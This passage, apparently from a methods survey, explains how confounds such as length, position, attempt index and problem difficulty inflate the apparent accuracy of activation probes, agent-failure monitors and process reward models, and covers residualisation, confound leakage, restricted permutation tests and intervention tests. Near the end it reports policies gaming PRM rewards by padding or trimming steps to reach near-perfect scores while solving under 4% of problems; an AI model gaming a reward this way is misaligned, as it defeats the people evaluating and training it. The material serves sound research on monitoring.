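The drop in the agent-failure study was larger. Naagarajan and Streif regressed their monitor's score on the logarithm of transcript length, and the AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, which left about three-fifths of the monitor's advantage over the chance level of 0.5. The text-embedding monitor was already close to chance and fell from 0.551 to 0.543.

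The fit used all 660 runs, including those being scored. This probably matters little here, because the line has only two coefficients and nobody trained a new detector on the residuals. A bigger concern is that one line covered both airline and retail tasks, where length relates to failure in opposite ways. If the monitor's score also varies with length differently in the two settings, a single line will remove the wrong amount in each, so separate lines would be safer. The correction also used transcript length, although step count was the stronger baseline.

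The 0.679 may therefore understate how well the monitor recognises failure, because the correction removed real signs of trouble that lengthen a run, or overstate it, because some effects of length remain.

### What a straight line leaves behind

Linear regression on position removes only the linear effect of position. Suppose a trace has five steps, at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 from the middle, and an activation takes the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The best straight line through these points is flat, so the regression subtracts the same constant from each. Even a linear probe can use the residuals to tell the ends of the trace from its middle. Replacing position in the regression with a separate indicator for each step would remove this pattern. But the activation could still vary more at some positions than at others, in which case the distribution of the residuals would still depend on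 position.

Combinations of coordinates can also carry information about z. If two coordinates are each 1 or −1 at random but their product always equals z, neither is correlated with z, so correcting them one at a time changes nothing. A nonlinear probe can still recover z by multiplying them.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, found that correcting each input separately can produce false positives for this kind of reason. They recommend correcting the predictions instead. A detector combines its inputs into one score, and a flexible curve is easier to fit to one score than to thousands of activations. Their method separates the performance that the nuisance variables can explain from performance independent of them.

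Fitting a flexible curve does not help if researchers choose the wrong nuisance variable. In the earlier retry example, suppose a detector scores the last attempt at each problem 1 and every other attempt 0, and has an AUROC of 0.88. A researcher who suspects that it relies on attempt number might regress its score on that number. The table shows the result.

| Attempt | Predicted score | Residual if last | Residual if not last |
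| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | −0.61 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.21 | – |

Residualising on attempt number makes the content-blind detector look better, with an AUROC of 0.99. The correction subtracts more from later attempts, so final attempts that came before the third, all of which are successes, rank at the top. The residuals have no linear correlation with attempt number, but they still depend on it because the amount subtracted varies from attempt to attempt.

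### Regression that adds label information

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) studied a more extreme version of this problem in *Confound-leakage*. Correcting a test item requires the item's own value of z. If z predicts the label, the correction can add information about the label to the features, even when the regression coefficients come only from training data.

A feature that equals 1 for 51% of positive items and 49% of negative ones, and 0 for the rest, is almost useless for prediction. If z matches the label, the regression subtracts 0.51 from the feature's value for every positive item and 0.49 for every negative one. Positive items now have the value −0.51 or 0.49, and negative items have −0.49 or 0.51. A decision tree, which splits items by comparing features with thresholds, can classify every item correctly from these four values.

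Hamdan and colleagues found the same effect in real data on which bank customers would open a term deposit. Treating the label itself as the nuisance variable raised a decision tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98. The corrected features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals, so the change would have been hard to notice. When they first shuffled each feature across customers, which destroyed any real signal, the AUROC still rose from 0.52 to 0.98.

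Nuisance variables can also leak when they match the label only partly, as real ones usually do. The team simulated nuisance variables whose correlation with the label ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and saw signs of leakage in five of ten datasets. In a clinical example, they predicted attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the speech of 126 people. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Most of the leakage seemed to come from the depression score, whose correlation with the diagnosis was 0.61. When they removed only that score from shuffled speech features, the AUROC was still 0.84.

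Linear probes are probably at much less risk, because the regression removes the differences in averages that they mostly rely on. Small neural networks are at greater risk. In the tests that used the label as the nuisance variable, these networks improved on seven of the ten datasets after the correction. Skewed features, features with few distinct values and large numbers of features all increased the risk.

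A rise in performance after residualisation is a warning sign of leakage, although it can also occur because the regression removed noise that was hiding a real signal. Repeating the correction on shuffled features helps to distinguish the two, since any performance above chance must then come from leakage. Hamdan and colleagues also recommend training a model on the fitted values, the part of each feature that the nuisance variable predicts. If these predict the label better than the original features do, leakage is likely. They know of no test that can rule it out. Even a fall in performance does not show that leakage is absent, because leakage can offset part of a larger loss.

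A drop in performance after residualisation needs its own controls. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested whether a language model's activations contain more than simple word associations by removing whatever a set of fixed word vectors could predict. It used two controls. The first removed a random part of the activations that accounted for the same share of their variance, to test whether any removal of that size would reduce performance as much. The second repeated the original procedure with the word vectors assigned to the wrong items, to test whether the effect depended on the correct pairing.

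These comparisons can show that a drop depends on the particular variable removed, but they would not have helped in the study of reasoning types. Assigning the benchmarks to the wrong questions would probably have left the probe's accuracy near 100%. The drop to 33.5% would then have looked like a specific effect of source, though it would equally have been a specific effect of reasoning type.

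## Shuffling labels and comparing like with like

Residualisation works only if the regression describes the nuisance variable's effect correctly. Researchers can avoid this requirement by comparing items with the same position, attempt index or problem, because a variable that is the same for both items cannot explain why one scores higher. They can compare the items directly or run a permutation test that shuffles labels only within groups that match in this way.

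### The ordinary permutation test

A permutation test estimates how well a detector would score if the labels had nothing to do with the items. The researcher computes a statistic T, such as the AUROC, then shuffles the labels B times and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that reach at least T) / (1 + B).

With very few items, the researcher can go through every arrangement instead. The earlier AUROC example had two wrong steps among five, so there are ten ways to assign the two "wrong" labels. The detector's AUROC was 0.83. Only two of the ten arrangements reach at least that value, the real one and the one that marks A and B as wrong, so p is 0.2.

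Ranking those steps by position gives the same AUROC and therefore the same p-value. With 500 steps instead of five, the detector and the position rule would both have tiny p-values. The test rejects the hypothesis that scores and labels are unrelated, and either an artefact or the intended concept makes that hypothesis false. Sahoo and colleagues' probe, which told three benchmarks apart with 100% accuracy, would get the lowest possible p-value, 0.0002 with 4,999 shuffles, whether it had learned types of reasoning or the layout of the questions.

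Free shuffling is still a good way to find faults in an experiment. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance on new data, and if it doesn't, information may be leaking from the test set into training. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probes trained on shuffled labels picked the best of several candidate answers 33% to 42% of the time, although chance was 28%. The cause is unknown. The paper therefore compares each probe with its own shuffled version instead of with chance, which cuts the weakest probe's advantage from 12 percentage points to 6.

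### Refitting the detector after each shuffle

If researchers train and test a probe on the same dataset by cross-validation, they should shuffle the labels before training and refit the probe after each shuffle. Otherwise the shuffle test accounts for chance in the choice of test items but not in training. A finished detector tested on new data doesn't need refitting, because its scores don't depend on the labels in that data.

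The choice of test can change the false alarm rate enough to matter, as simulations in *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) found. The paper studies benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. It uses a probe on the model's activations to separate the suspect questions from similar questions the model cannot have seen. In simulations without contamination, a test at the 5% level should raise false alarms at most 5% of the time. Resampling the questions with the probe fixed gave false alarms in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs, depending on the setting. A permutation test that refitted the probe gave them in 2.0% to 2.5%.

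Ridge regression lets us refit a probe quickly on hundreds of label shuffles. With a fixed penalty, its predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, so û = Πy, where y holds the labels and the matrix Π depends only on the activations and the division into folds. Once Π is computed, each shuffle takes one matrix multiplication.

Excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a baseline that uses only surface features of the text. Testing this difference directly in simulations without contamination gave a false-alarm rate of 3% when the baseline had 96 features and 99% when it had 1,200. The extra features made the baseline harder to fit, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 and the probe appeared to add more. The same could happen with any content-blind baseline that has many features and few training items.

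Braun therefore tests how accuracy changes from layer to layer, using weights w that sum to zero so that any constant baseline cancels out. Surface differences can also become easier to read in later layers, so the protocol subtracts a placebo, which is the accuracy of a probe that separates two groups of unseen questions with different surface features:

T = Σ w_ℓ (accuracy at layer ℓ − placebo accuracy at layer ℓ).

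In one simulator, when the surface signal grew by half from the first layer to the last, this subtraction cut the false-alarm rate from 72% to 5%.

On real models the placebo caused a new problem, because it is an estimate and the permutation test treated it as exact. When Braun recomputed it with different random splits, the amount subtracted varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled statistic did. Including this variation raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The protocol did not detect contamination even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, so it has so far been useful mostly for the errors it exposed.

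### Shuffling only within groups

A restricted permutation test keeps the link between the nuisance variable and the label and breaks every other link. For position, it works as follows:

1. Group the steps by position.
2. Train the detector on the real labels and compute its AUROC on held-out traces.
3. Shuffle the labels among steps at the same position, separately within each fold. Each position keeps its original number of wrong steps.
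4. Train the detector again on the shuffled labels, choosing its settings by the same procedure, and compute the AUROC against the shuffled held-out labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and calculate the p-value as before.

Suppose a dataset has 100 steps at position 2, of which 10 are wrong, and 100 at position 8, of which 60 are wrong. A detector that uses only position has an AUROC of 0.77. Shuffling labels freely across all steps lowers this to about 0.5, so the detector's result looks highly significant. Shuffling within positions leaves it at about 0.77, because a refitted detector can still learn that steps at position 8 are more often wrong. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would have to be using something besides position.

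The groups can also be attempts with the same index or answers to the same problem. For a variable such as length, where few items share an exact value, researchers have to group items by range, which removes only part of the effect. In the earlier eight-step traces whose labels cannot return to "correct", step number alone gave an AUROC of 0.69. Step number still gives 0.60 when prefixes are compared only within steps 1–4 and within steps 5–8.

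### Exchangeability

A permutation test is valid if the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling would not change their joint distribution when the null hypothesis is true. In *A nonparametric graphical tests of significance in functional GLM*, Mrkvička, Roskovec and Rost (2019) use a medical trial in which results depend on age to illustrate how exchangeability can fail. A free shuffle could put all the old patients in one treatment group and all the young ones in the other, which would make the effect of age look like an effect of treatment.

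Steps from the same trace are also not individually exchangeable. If every step after the first error must be labelled wrong, shuffling labels individually could produce a forbidden sequence such as wrong, correct, wrong. Swapping whole label sequences between traces of equal length is safer because it preserves the error rate at each position and the pattern within each trace.

*Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (Manage, Accorsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that free shuffling causes false positives for a similar reason in microbiome studies that sample the same people repeatedly. In one example, researchers test whether infants' delivery mode is associated with their later samples. Samples from one infant resemble each other and share a delivery mode, so 20 samples from one infant provide much less evidence than samples from 20 infants. The test therefore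 has to shuffle delivery modes between infants and keep each infant's samples together. Likewise, if researchers copy a trace's outcome to every step, they have one label per trace and should shuffle outcomes between whole traces.

Shuffling residuals is an unreliable way to adjust for nuisance variables without forming groups, because it produces too many false positives. In this kind of test, the researcher regresses both the scores and the labels on the nuisance variables, shuffles one set of residuals, and counts how often the two sets correlate as strongly as before. *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem for canonical correlation analysis, which looks for combinations of variables in one set that correlate with combinations in another. Regression makes the residuals uncorrelated with every nuisance variable,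 which leaves them fewer ways to vary. The two original sets of residuals obey the same constraints, but a shuffled set does not, so chance correlations tend to be larger in the original data than in the shuffled data.

For scores that are pure noise, the typical size of a chance correlation is 1/√(N − R) before shuffling and 1/√(N − 1) after, where N is the number of items and R is the number of nuisance columns, including the constant. With 1,000 steps and position as the only nuisance variable, the two sizes are almost equal. But adjusting for problem requires about one column per problem. With 100 problems and two attempts at each, the sizes are 0.10 before shuffling and 0.07 after, so a test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 16% of the time.

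Winkler and colleagues solve this by converting the N residuals into N − R values that are free of the constraints and shuffling those. The usual conversion mixes information from different items, so it can't be used when shuffling within groups. For that case, they give a second version in which each value still corresponds to one item.

The Freedman–Lane method, from 1983, is a simpler alternative. Applied to a detector's score s, a label y and a nuisance variable z, it has four steps:

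1. Regress s on y and z together, and record the coefficient of y.
2. Regress s on z alone, and keep the fitted values and the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the fitted values. The resulting artificial scores still depend on z but have no further link to y.
4. Regress the artificial scores on y and z, and record the new coefficient of y. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and compare the coefficients with the one from step 1.

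Step 4 adjusts the artificial scores for z just as step 1 adjusted the real ones. Plain shuffling of residuals omits this second adjustment. The method is approximate, and in simulations by Mrkvička and colleagues it produced slightly more false positives than the intended 5%. It also depends on a regression, so the artificial scores will not resemble real ones if the regression describes the effect of z badly. Its main advantage over grouping is that it can handle length without dividing it into ranges.

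### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed a related worry, that a probe may succeed by memorising its training data. They train a second probe of the same design on arbitrary labels. To check a probe for parts of speech, for example, they give each word a random tag and use the same tag wherever the word appears, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising words. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second probe's accuracy.

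Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted this method to position. They had two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions from 25 tasks, once with written reasoning and once with an immediate answer. They then copied the activations at one token of the reasoning into the end of the prompt in the immediate-answer run. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the copied activations "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a separate linear probe for each task and model to predict this label.

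Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The researchers trained two control probes for each real one. In the origin control, all activations at the same token position get one random label, so the probe can succeed only by identifying where an activation comes from. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, as in the restricted test above. The table shows averages over the 25 tasks.

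| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 probes. The lowest value was 0.042, for Qwen on a causal-judgement task where the probe scored only 0.524 and did worse than its origin control. The probes also worked to some extent on tasks they were not trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.663 for LLaMA and 0.630 for Qwen, compared with 0.518 and 0.507 for the within-position controls.

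This is good evidence that the probes use something besides position, but that could be a property of the question, such as its difficulty. Shuffling labels among activations at the same position moves the labels between questions. If almost any activation recovers the answer to an easy question, a probe that detects easy questions would beat the control. The researchers could not shuffle within both position and question, because each question has one trace and therefore one set of activations at each position. Comparing activations from the same question would hold difficulty fixed but let position vary.

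Mehrafarin and Konstas also built a direction for each question that points towards its recovering activations and away from its failed ones. Turning the activations at the end of the prompt to this direction raised LLaMA's accuracy on immediate answers from 46% to 85%. But building the direction requires knowing the correct answer, and a direction averaged over all questions in a task left accuracy at 46%. The gain therefore seems to come from information about the particular question, not from a general sign of useful reasoning that a detector could use.

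### Pairs within and between groups

The earlier formula that splits a pooled AUROC into within-group and between-group parts comes from counting pairs. Let W be the number of positive–negative pairs whose two items belong to the same group, and V the number whose items belong to different groups. Let w and v be the numbers of these that the detector orders correctly, with ties counting half. Then

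AUROC = (w + v) / (W + V) = λ × (w/W) + (1 − λ) × (v/V), where λ = W / (W + V).

If a detector's score depends only on the group, every pair within a group is tied, so w = W/2 and the within-group AUROC is exactly 0.5, however high the pooled AUROC is.

In the earlier retry example, ranking attempts by index had a pooled AUROC of 0.62. Of the 814,000 pairs, 325,200 compare attempts with the same index, so λ is 0.40. This ranking scores 0.5 on those pairs and 0.70 on the rest, so the pooled AUROC is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.62.

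The within-group score rules out only the variable that defines the groups. Among attempts with the same index, the rule that predicts success for the last attempt at each problem scores 0.97 in this example, without using any content. Grouping by problem does not help either. Each solved problem has one success, which comes after all the failures, so attempt index alone ranks the success above every failure. This reverses the pattern in the pooled data, where later attempts succeed less often. To keep the last attempt from revealing success, researchers need to run the same number of attempts at every problem, including after a success.

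### Comparing answers to the same problem

Bulut used independent answers of this kind to re-examine early prediction of success. David's probe had reached an AUROC of 0.84 from four tokens of reasoning, but on data with one trace per problem. Bulut trained a similar probe on public data with 256 answers by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 MATH problems. He measured pooled AUROC on eight answers per problem, and within-problem AUROC on all 5,632 answers to the 22 problems with enough of both right and wrong answers.

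| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The 95% interval for the within-problem score at four tokens is 0.466 to 0.527, and none of the ten points tested differed clearly from chance. The pooled score also fell quickly, which fits Bulut's explanation that the first few activations still reflect the prompt and that this trace fades as the model writes. The two columns use different sets of answers, so the formula above does not apply to them. But the 22 problems contain 94% of failures, so the within-problem result covers most of what a detector would need to catch.

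Difficulty alone can produce higher scores than any in the table. Scoring each answer by how often the other 255 answers to its problem were right gave 0.981 on the pooled set. A similar method, mentioned earlier, scored 0.873 on DeepSeek-R1 answers, usually using a single other answer. The method reached 0.917 on multiple-choice science questions, so the effect is not limited to mathematics.

These difficulty scores have a within-problem AUROC of 0, not 0.5, because leaving out an answer's own result gives every wrong answer a higher score than every right answer to the same problem. If three of five answers are right, each right answer has two right answers among the other four, while each wrong answer has three. Researchers who use such a score as a baseline should compare a detector's within-problem AUROC with 0.5, not with the baseline's.

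In a separate experiment with two small models, Bulut fixed the analysis in advance and tested whether signals from the first 512 tokens, including the model's uncertainty and changes in its activations, improve on a baseline of question features such as topic and rated difficulty. On 33 held-out runs, the signals raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.167. For a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, they lowered it from 0.88 to 0.78. Both changes could be due to chance. The test is weak evidence that early signals add nothing, because the upper end of the first interval would bring the AUROC close to 1, and because the baseline already ranked the test runs perfectly for one of the two models, leaving no room for improvement.

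A probe trained on pooled data may also miss a within-problem signal because difficulty is easier to learn. After the planned tests, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations and trained a new probe. Within problems, the new probe scored 0.490 at four tokens, 0.556 at 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Shuffling labels within problems gave averages from 0.47 to 0.54, so 0.556 is slightly better than chance. But he used only 12 shuffles, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/13, or about 0.08.

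With a separate probe for each problem, most of this signal came from three of the 22 problems, where failures were rare. In two of those three, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered with almost no reasoning. So even within a single problem, the probe may be detecting a tendency to write little.

The same paper applies fair comparison to rollouts. If the continuations have a fixed token limit, the success rate may jump partway through a trace. The jump can mean that the reasoning so far is valuable, or only that the remaining work now fits the limit. Bulut therefore compared each continuation with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. Across 178 combinations of problem and model, he found one in which the existing reasoning raised the success rate by at least 50 points, to 75% or more, on a problem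 that a fresh start with 4,096 tokens could not solve. Existing reasoning still helped in smaller ways. Continuing beat restarting in all nine closely matched comparisons, by a median of 31 points. A rollout label thus partly measures how much of the token budget a trace has already used.

### Answer timing in a looped model

Some early signals remain when answers to the same question are compared. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studies Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, on synthetic logic questions. It uses a probe that reads the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes answers that have already stated a conclusion. On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens.

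That gap shrank considerably when a second set of 1,164 questions allowed a stronger baseline, which included features of the question such as the number of facts and the length of the proof. Adding the activations to this baseline raised the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain just includes zero. However, in 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

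Most of this within-question signal seems to come from the timing of answers. The second set has 237 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, and in 78% of them the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. This analysis came after the main result, and the second figure comes from only 52 pairs, so it could easily be ten points off. Still, the analysis suggests that the probe largely detects early conclusions, which are usually wrong on these questions.

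A word-frequency classifier that read the same 48 tokens also ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly. The activations may therefore contain little information about which answer is right beyond what is already in the text.

### Groups with only one class

A group in which every item has the same label provides no pairs of differently labelled items to compare, and shuffling labels inside it changes nothing. In the reasoning-type study, each benchmark contained one type of reasoning, so shuffling within benchmarks always gives the original arrangement. The p-value is therefore 1, and there is no within-group AUROC to compute. Unlike residualisation, the restricted test shows that these data cannot settle the question. Manage and colleagues make the same point about delivery mode, which never varies within an infant, so shuffling samples within infants cannot test its effect.

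A few mixed groups may not be enough to produce a small p-value. If each problem has one right and one wrong answer, four problems allow 2⁴ = 16 arrangements of the labels, so p cannot fall below about 0.06. Five problems allow 32, so p can reach about 0.03, but only if the detector ranks every pair correctly.

Mixed groups are scarce when a model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. With four independent attempts per problem, about 88% of problems have both outcomes at a 50% success rate, but only about 19% do at 95%. In practice the share is lower because failures cluster on a few hard problems. The looped-model study ran 2,000 GSM8K problems and got usable pairs from only 93 of them. The probe ranked 53% of those pairs correctly, with an interval from 45% to 61%, which is consistent with no signal or a modest one. On a second version of the model, only 74 logic questions had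 both outcomes, and the result of 57% was equally inconclusive, so neither test shows a failure to replicate.

Researchers can get more mixed groups by choosing problems of medium difficulty and sampling many answers to each, but this changes which failures they study. A problem with 128 right and 128 wrong answers contributes 16,384 pairs, while one with 10 wrong answers out of 256 contributes 2,460. An average over pairs therefore gives little weight to rare failures on easy problems, where Bulut found the clearest within-problem signal. He also reported an average weighted by the number of failures, but that too favours hard problems. Giving every problem equal weight would make rare failures count more, but the estimate would be noisier because it is hard to measure how well the detector ranks failures on a problem that has only a few.

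## Length and position in process reward models

The tests so far use existing data. With text, researchers can also lengthen or move a step without changing whether it is correct, then score it again and compare the two scores.

### Changing only the nuisance variable

This is an intervention test. It averages r(x′) − r(x) over many steps, where r is the detector's score, x is the original step and x′ is the edited step. Step 2 of the baker's trace, "6 × 12 = 74", could become "We multiply the 6 boxes by the 12 rolls in each box, and 6 × 12 = 74". The new step is longer but still wrong, so correctness cannot explain a higher score.

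A correlation between score and length would not show that a detector uses length, because longer text may be better. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) sorted model-written solutions by the reward they had received. The median length was 1,211 words among 1,000 high-reward solutions and 453 among 1,000 low-reward ones. A detector that did well on such data could be using the reasoning, the length or both.

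The test is reliable only if the edit keeps the label the same, which someone has to check, and changes nothing else that matters. Lengthening a step, for example, may also make it clearer. A shift in the score does not mean that the detector ignores content. Researchers can judge how much the shift matters by comparing it with the usual gap between correct and incorrect items, as Klein did with the surgeons' and nurses' biographies.

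### Longer steps with the same meaning

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CoLD*, applied this test to length in PRMs. They lengthened steps in two ways, by writing each step out twice and by having the language model DeepSeek reword it at greater length while keeping its meaning and validity. The longer versions consistently scored higher. The evidence is a plot of scores against lengths, so the size of the effect is unclear.

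Each method has a weakness. DeepSeek may have made some steps easier to follow, and doubling a step keeps its content but produces text that people rarely write. Because the two methods' results agree, length is the most likely explanation.

The finding may not hold for every PRM or every kind of rewording. *Reward Under Attack*, an ICML 2026 paper that stress-tested leading PRMs, reports that rewording a correct solution barely changes its score. The two results are compatible if the rewording left the length about the same or if the PRMs differed.

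Zheng and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. A step S determines its own length L and its correctness C, and the PRM's score P should depend on the step only through correctness:

S → C → P.

The experiment suggests a second path, S → L → P. A further variable, N, stands for influences such as fluency and type of problem, which the team considers minor, although the experiment did not vary them. The length bias of a step is then

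Bias(S) = r(S) − r(S with a different length),

where the second version has the same meaning and correctness. The graph also explains why simply removing the correlation between score and length can go wrong. Length and correctness may be related, for instance because a step of one or two words can hardly contain a full argument, and in that case some of the correlation is legitimate.

### Extra steps, new orders and confident phrases

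Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five PRMs with three kinds of edit:

- Extra steps restate what the solution has already established, as in "Let me restate what we have so far".
- Reordering moves steps that do not depend on each other. If a solution computes a = 2 × 3, then b = 5 − 1, then a + b, the first two steps can trade places.
- Confidence markers add phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition" to each step.

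The researchers used 4,687 solutions to problems from MATH, GSM8K and PRMBench, a benchmark for process reward models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions, with instructions to insert an error near the middle of about half. Each solution's score was the average of its step scores, and its label recorded whether the final answer was right.

The table shows the correlation between each model's scores and the labels before the edits, how far that correlation fell, and how many solutions' scores rose by more than 10%. The judge is a small Llama model asked whether the solution is correct.

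| Model | Correlation before | Fall: extra steps | Fall: reordering | Raised by extra steps | Raised by reordering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
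| Llama judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | – | – |

Reordering did the most damage to Math-Shepherd and Skywork, and extra steps did the most to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek. RLHFlow looks robust only because its scores had little relation to correctness even before the edits. Confidence markers had little effect, lowering no model's correlation by more than 0.02. A developer therefore cannot assume that a weakness found in one PRM exists in another, or that the PRM with the best correlation on unedited solutions is the hardest to mislead.

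Part of the effect of extra steps is arithmetic. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and someone adds m steps with an average score of q, the average changes by

m/(k + m) × (q − r̄).

Adding two restatements that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the solution's average score from 0.6 to 0.7. The PRM may have scored every step sensibly, since a restatement of something true is also true. Extra steps cannot raise a solution's score under the lowest-score rule that Wang and colleagues used with Math-Shepherd, so the table may overstate how much they would raise Math-Shepherd's scores in its original setting.

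The reordering results are harder to interpret. A left-to-right PRM scores each step based on the steps before it, so moving a step changes its context as well as its position. Some of the new orders were also not random, because they put the step with the highest PRM score first or last.

Some reorderings probably also damaged the reasoning, and a PRM should score those lower. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid. At that rate, about 565 of the original 5,000 solutions would have had invalid reorderings, but the team removed only 313 solutions for any reason.

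Shihab and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to random noise. Noise unrelated to both the score and correctness would shrink the correlation by the factor σ/√(σ² + τ²), where σ² is the variance of the original scores and τ² that of the noise. Math-Shepherd's correlation fell from 0.381 to 0.229, which would require noise with about 1.8 times the variance of the original scores. But the paper also reports that reordering raised the scores of wrong solutions and left those of right solutions roughly unchanged, so the change depends on correctness and is not random noise. For anyone using the PRM to choose between solutions, this is worse than random noise because it favours the wrong ones.

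### Formatting features inside one PRM

An intervention shows that a PRM's score responds to an edit but does not show what the PRM is computing. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM after finding that it helped some language models and not others. They had each model write five versions of its next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and continued from there. This raised the accuracy of standard mathematics models by up to about 70% in relative terms. It did not help three reasoning models, and lowered accuracy by 14% in the worst case.

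They then trained linear probes to predict the PRM's score from its own activations at each layer. For standard solutions, probes on the early layers predicted almost nothing, and the probes improved only in the second half of the network. For the reasoning models' traces, a probe on the second layer already explained over 60% of the variation in scores. Early layers have done little processing, so the team took this as a sign that the PRM was scoring these traces by surface features.

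To find out which surface properties were involved, they trained sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set, in the hope that each feature responds to one recognisable thing. The one for layer 15 had 32,768 features, with an average of 60 allowed to be active at a time. The team looked for features much more active on the reasoning models' traces than on standard solutions, and found 50. They judged that 10 responded to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical writing, and the other 40 to whitespace, special characters, punctuation and the like.

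Those 40 features make up 80% of the selected features, not 80% of what the PRM uses. The selection would favour formatting features in almost any PRM, because both groups of models were solving problems from the same three datasets, so the features that distinguish them are likely to concern style. The analysis does not show that the 40 features affect the score. Removing the unusual whitespace from a trace and rescoring it would test that, as would switching the features off inside the network.

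Reliance on formatting is still a plausible explanation for the poor results with reasoning models. Another is that the team ended a step at every blank line. Reasoning models write many short paragraphs, some of which may contain too little for any PRM to assess.

### Training a model on the score

An artefact does more harm once someone optimises against the score, as developers do when they use a PRM to train another model, called the policy. If the PRM gives long steps higher scores, the policy receives higher rewards when it produces them, and training makes it more likely to produce them again. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the PRM beyond those rewards.

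Work published in April and December 2025 found that policies trained on PRM scores can pad their solutions with extra steps or cut them to very few. Either result can come from how the step scores are combined into a reward, because the policy can earn more by changing the number of steps without reasoning better. Suppose every step scores 0.9. If the reward is the sum of the scores, ten steps earn 9 and four earn 3.6, so the policy gains by writing more steps. If the reward is the product, ten steps earn 0.35 and four earn 0.66, so it gains by writing fewer.

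*Reward Under Attack* reports the most extreme result. Policies trained to raise their PRM scores earned nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right. The PRMs also missed many errors that the researchers inserted on purpose. From these results, the paper concludes that current PRMs behave more like detectors of fluent writing than checkers of reasoning.

This is strong evidence against relying on predictive accuracy alone when the score will serve as a reward. A PRM's accuracy is measured on solutions that people or models wrote without optimising for its score, and training moves the policy towards solutions on which that accuracy no longer holds. The result does not show that length or position was the cause, however, because a PRM that had learned a good but incomplete approximation of correctness could also fail on text that a policy had optimised against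 it.

### Correcting the score for length

Zheng and colleagues tried three corrections. The simplest is a length penalty, r* = r − αℓ, where ℓ is the number of tokens in the step and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The second correction trains a small model b, the bias estimator, to predict how much of the score comes from length, then subtracts a multiple of its output from the score. Training pushes the correlation between the corrected score and length towards zero among correct steps and, separately, among incorrect steps. Like Klein's within-class estimates, this should preserve any legitimate link between length and correctness. A second term in the loss keeps the corrected score predictive of the labels.

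The third method trains the PRM and the bias estimator together. The loss favours PRM scores that are uncorrelated with length and estimator scores that are strongly correlated with it. The method computes these correlations over all steps at once. If correct steps tend to be longer in the training data, this correction pushes the PRM to discard some information about correctness, the same over-adjustment problem that occurs with residualisation.

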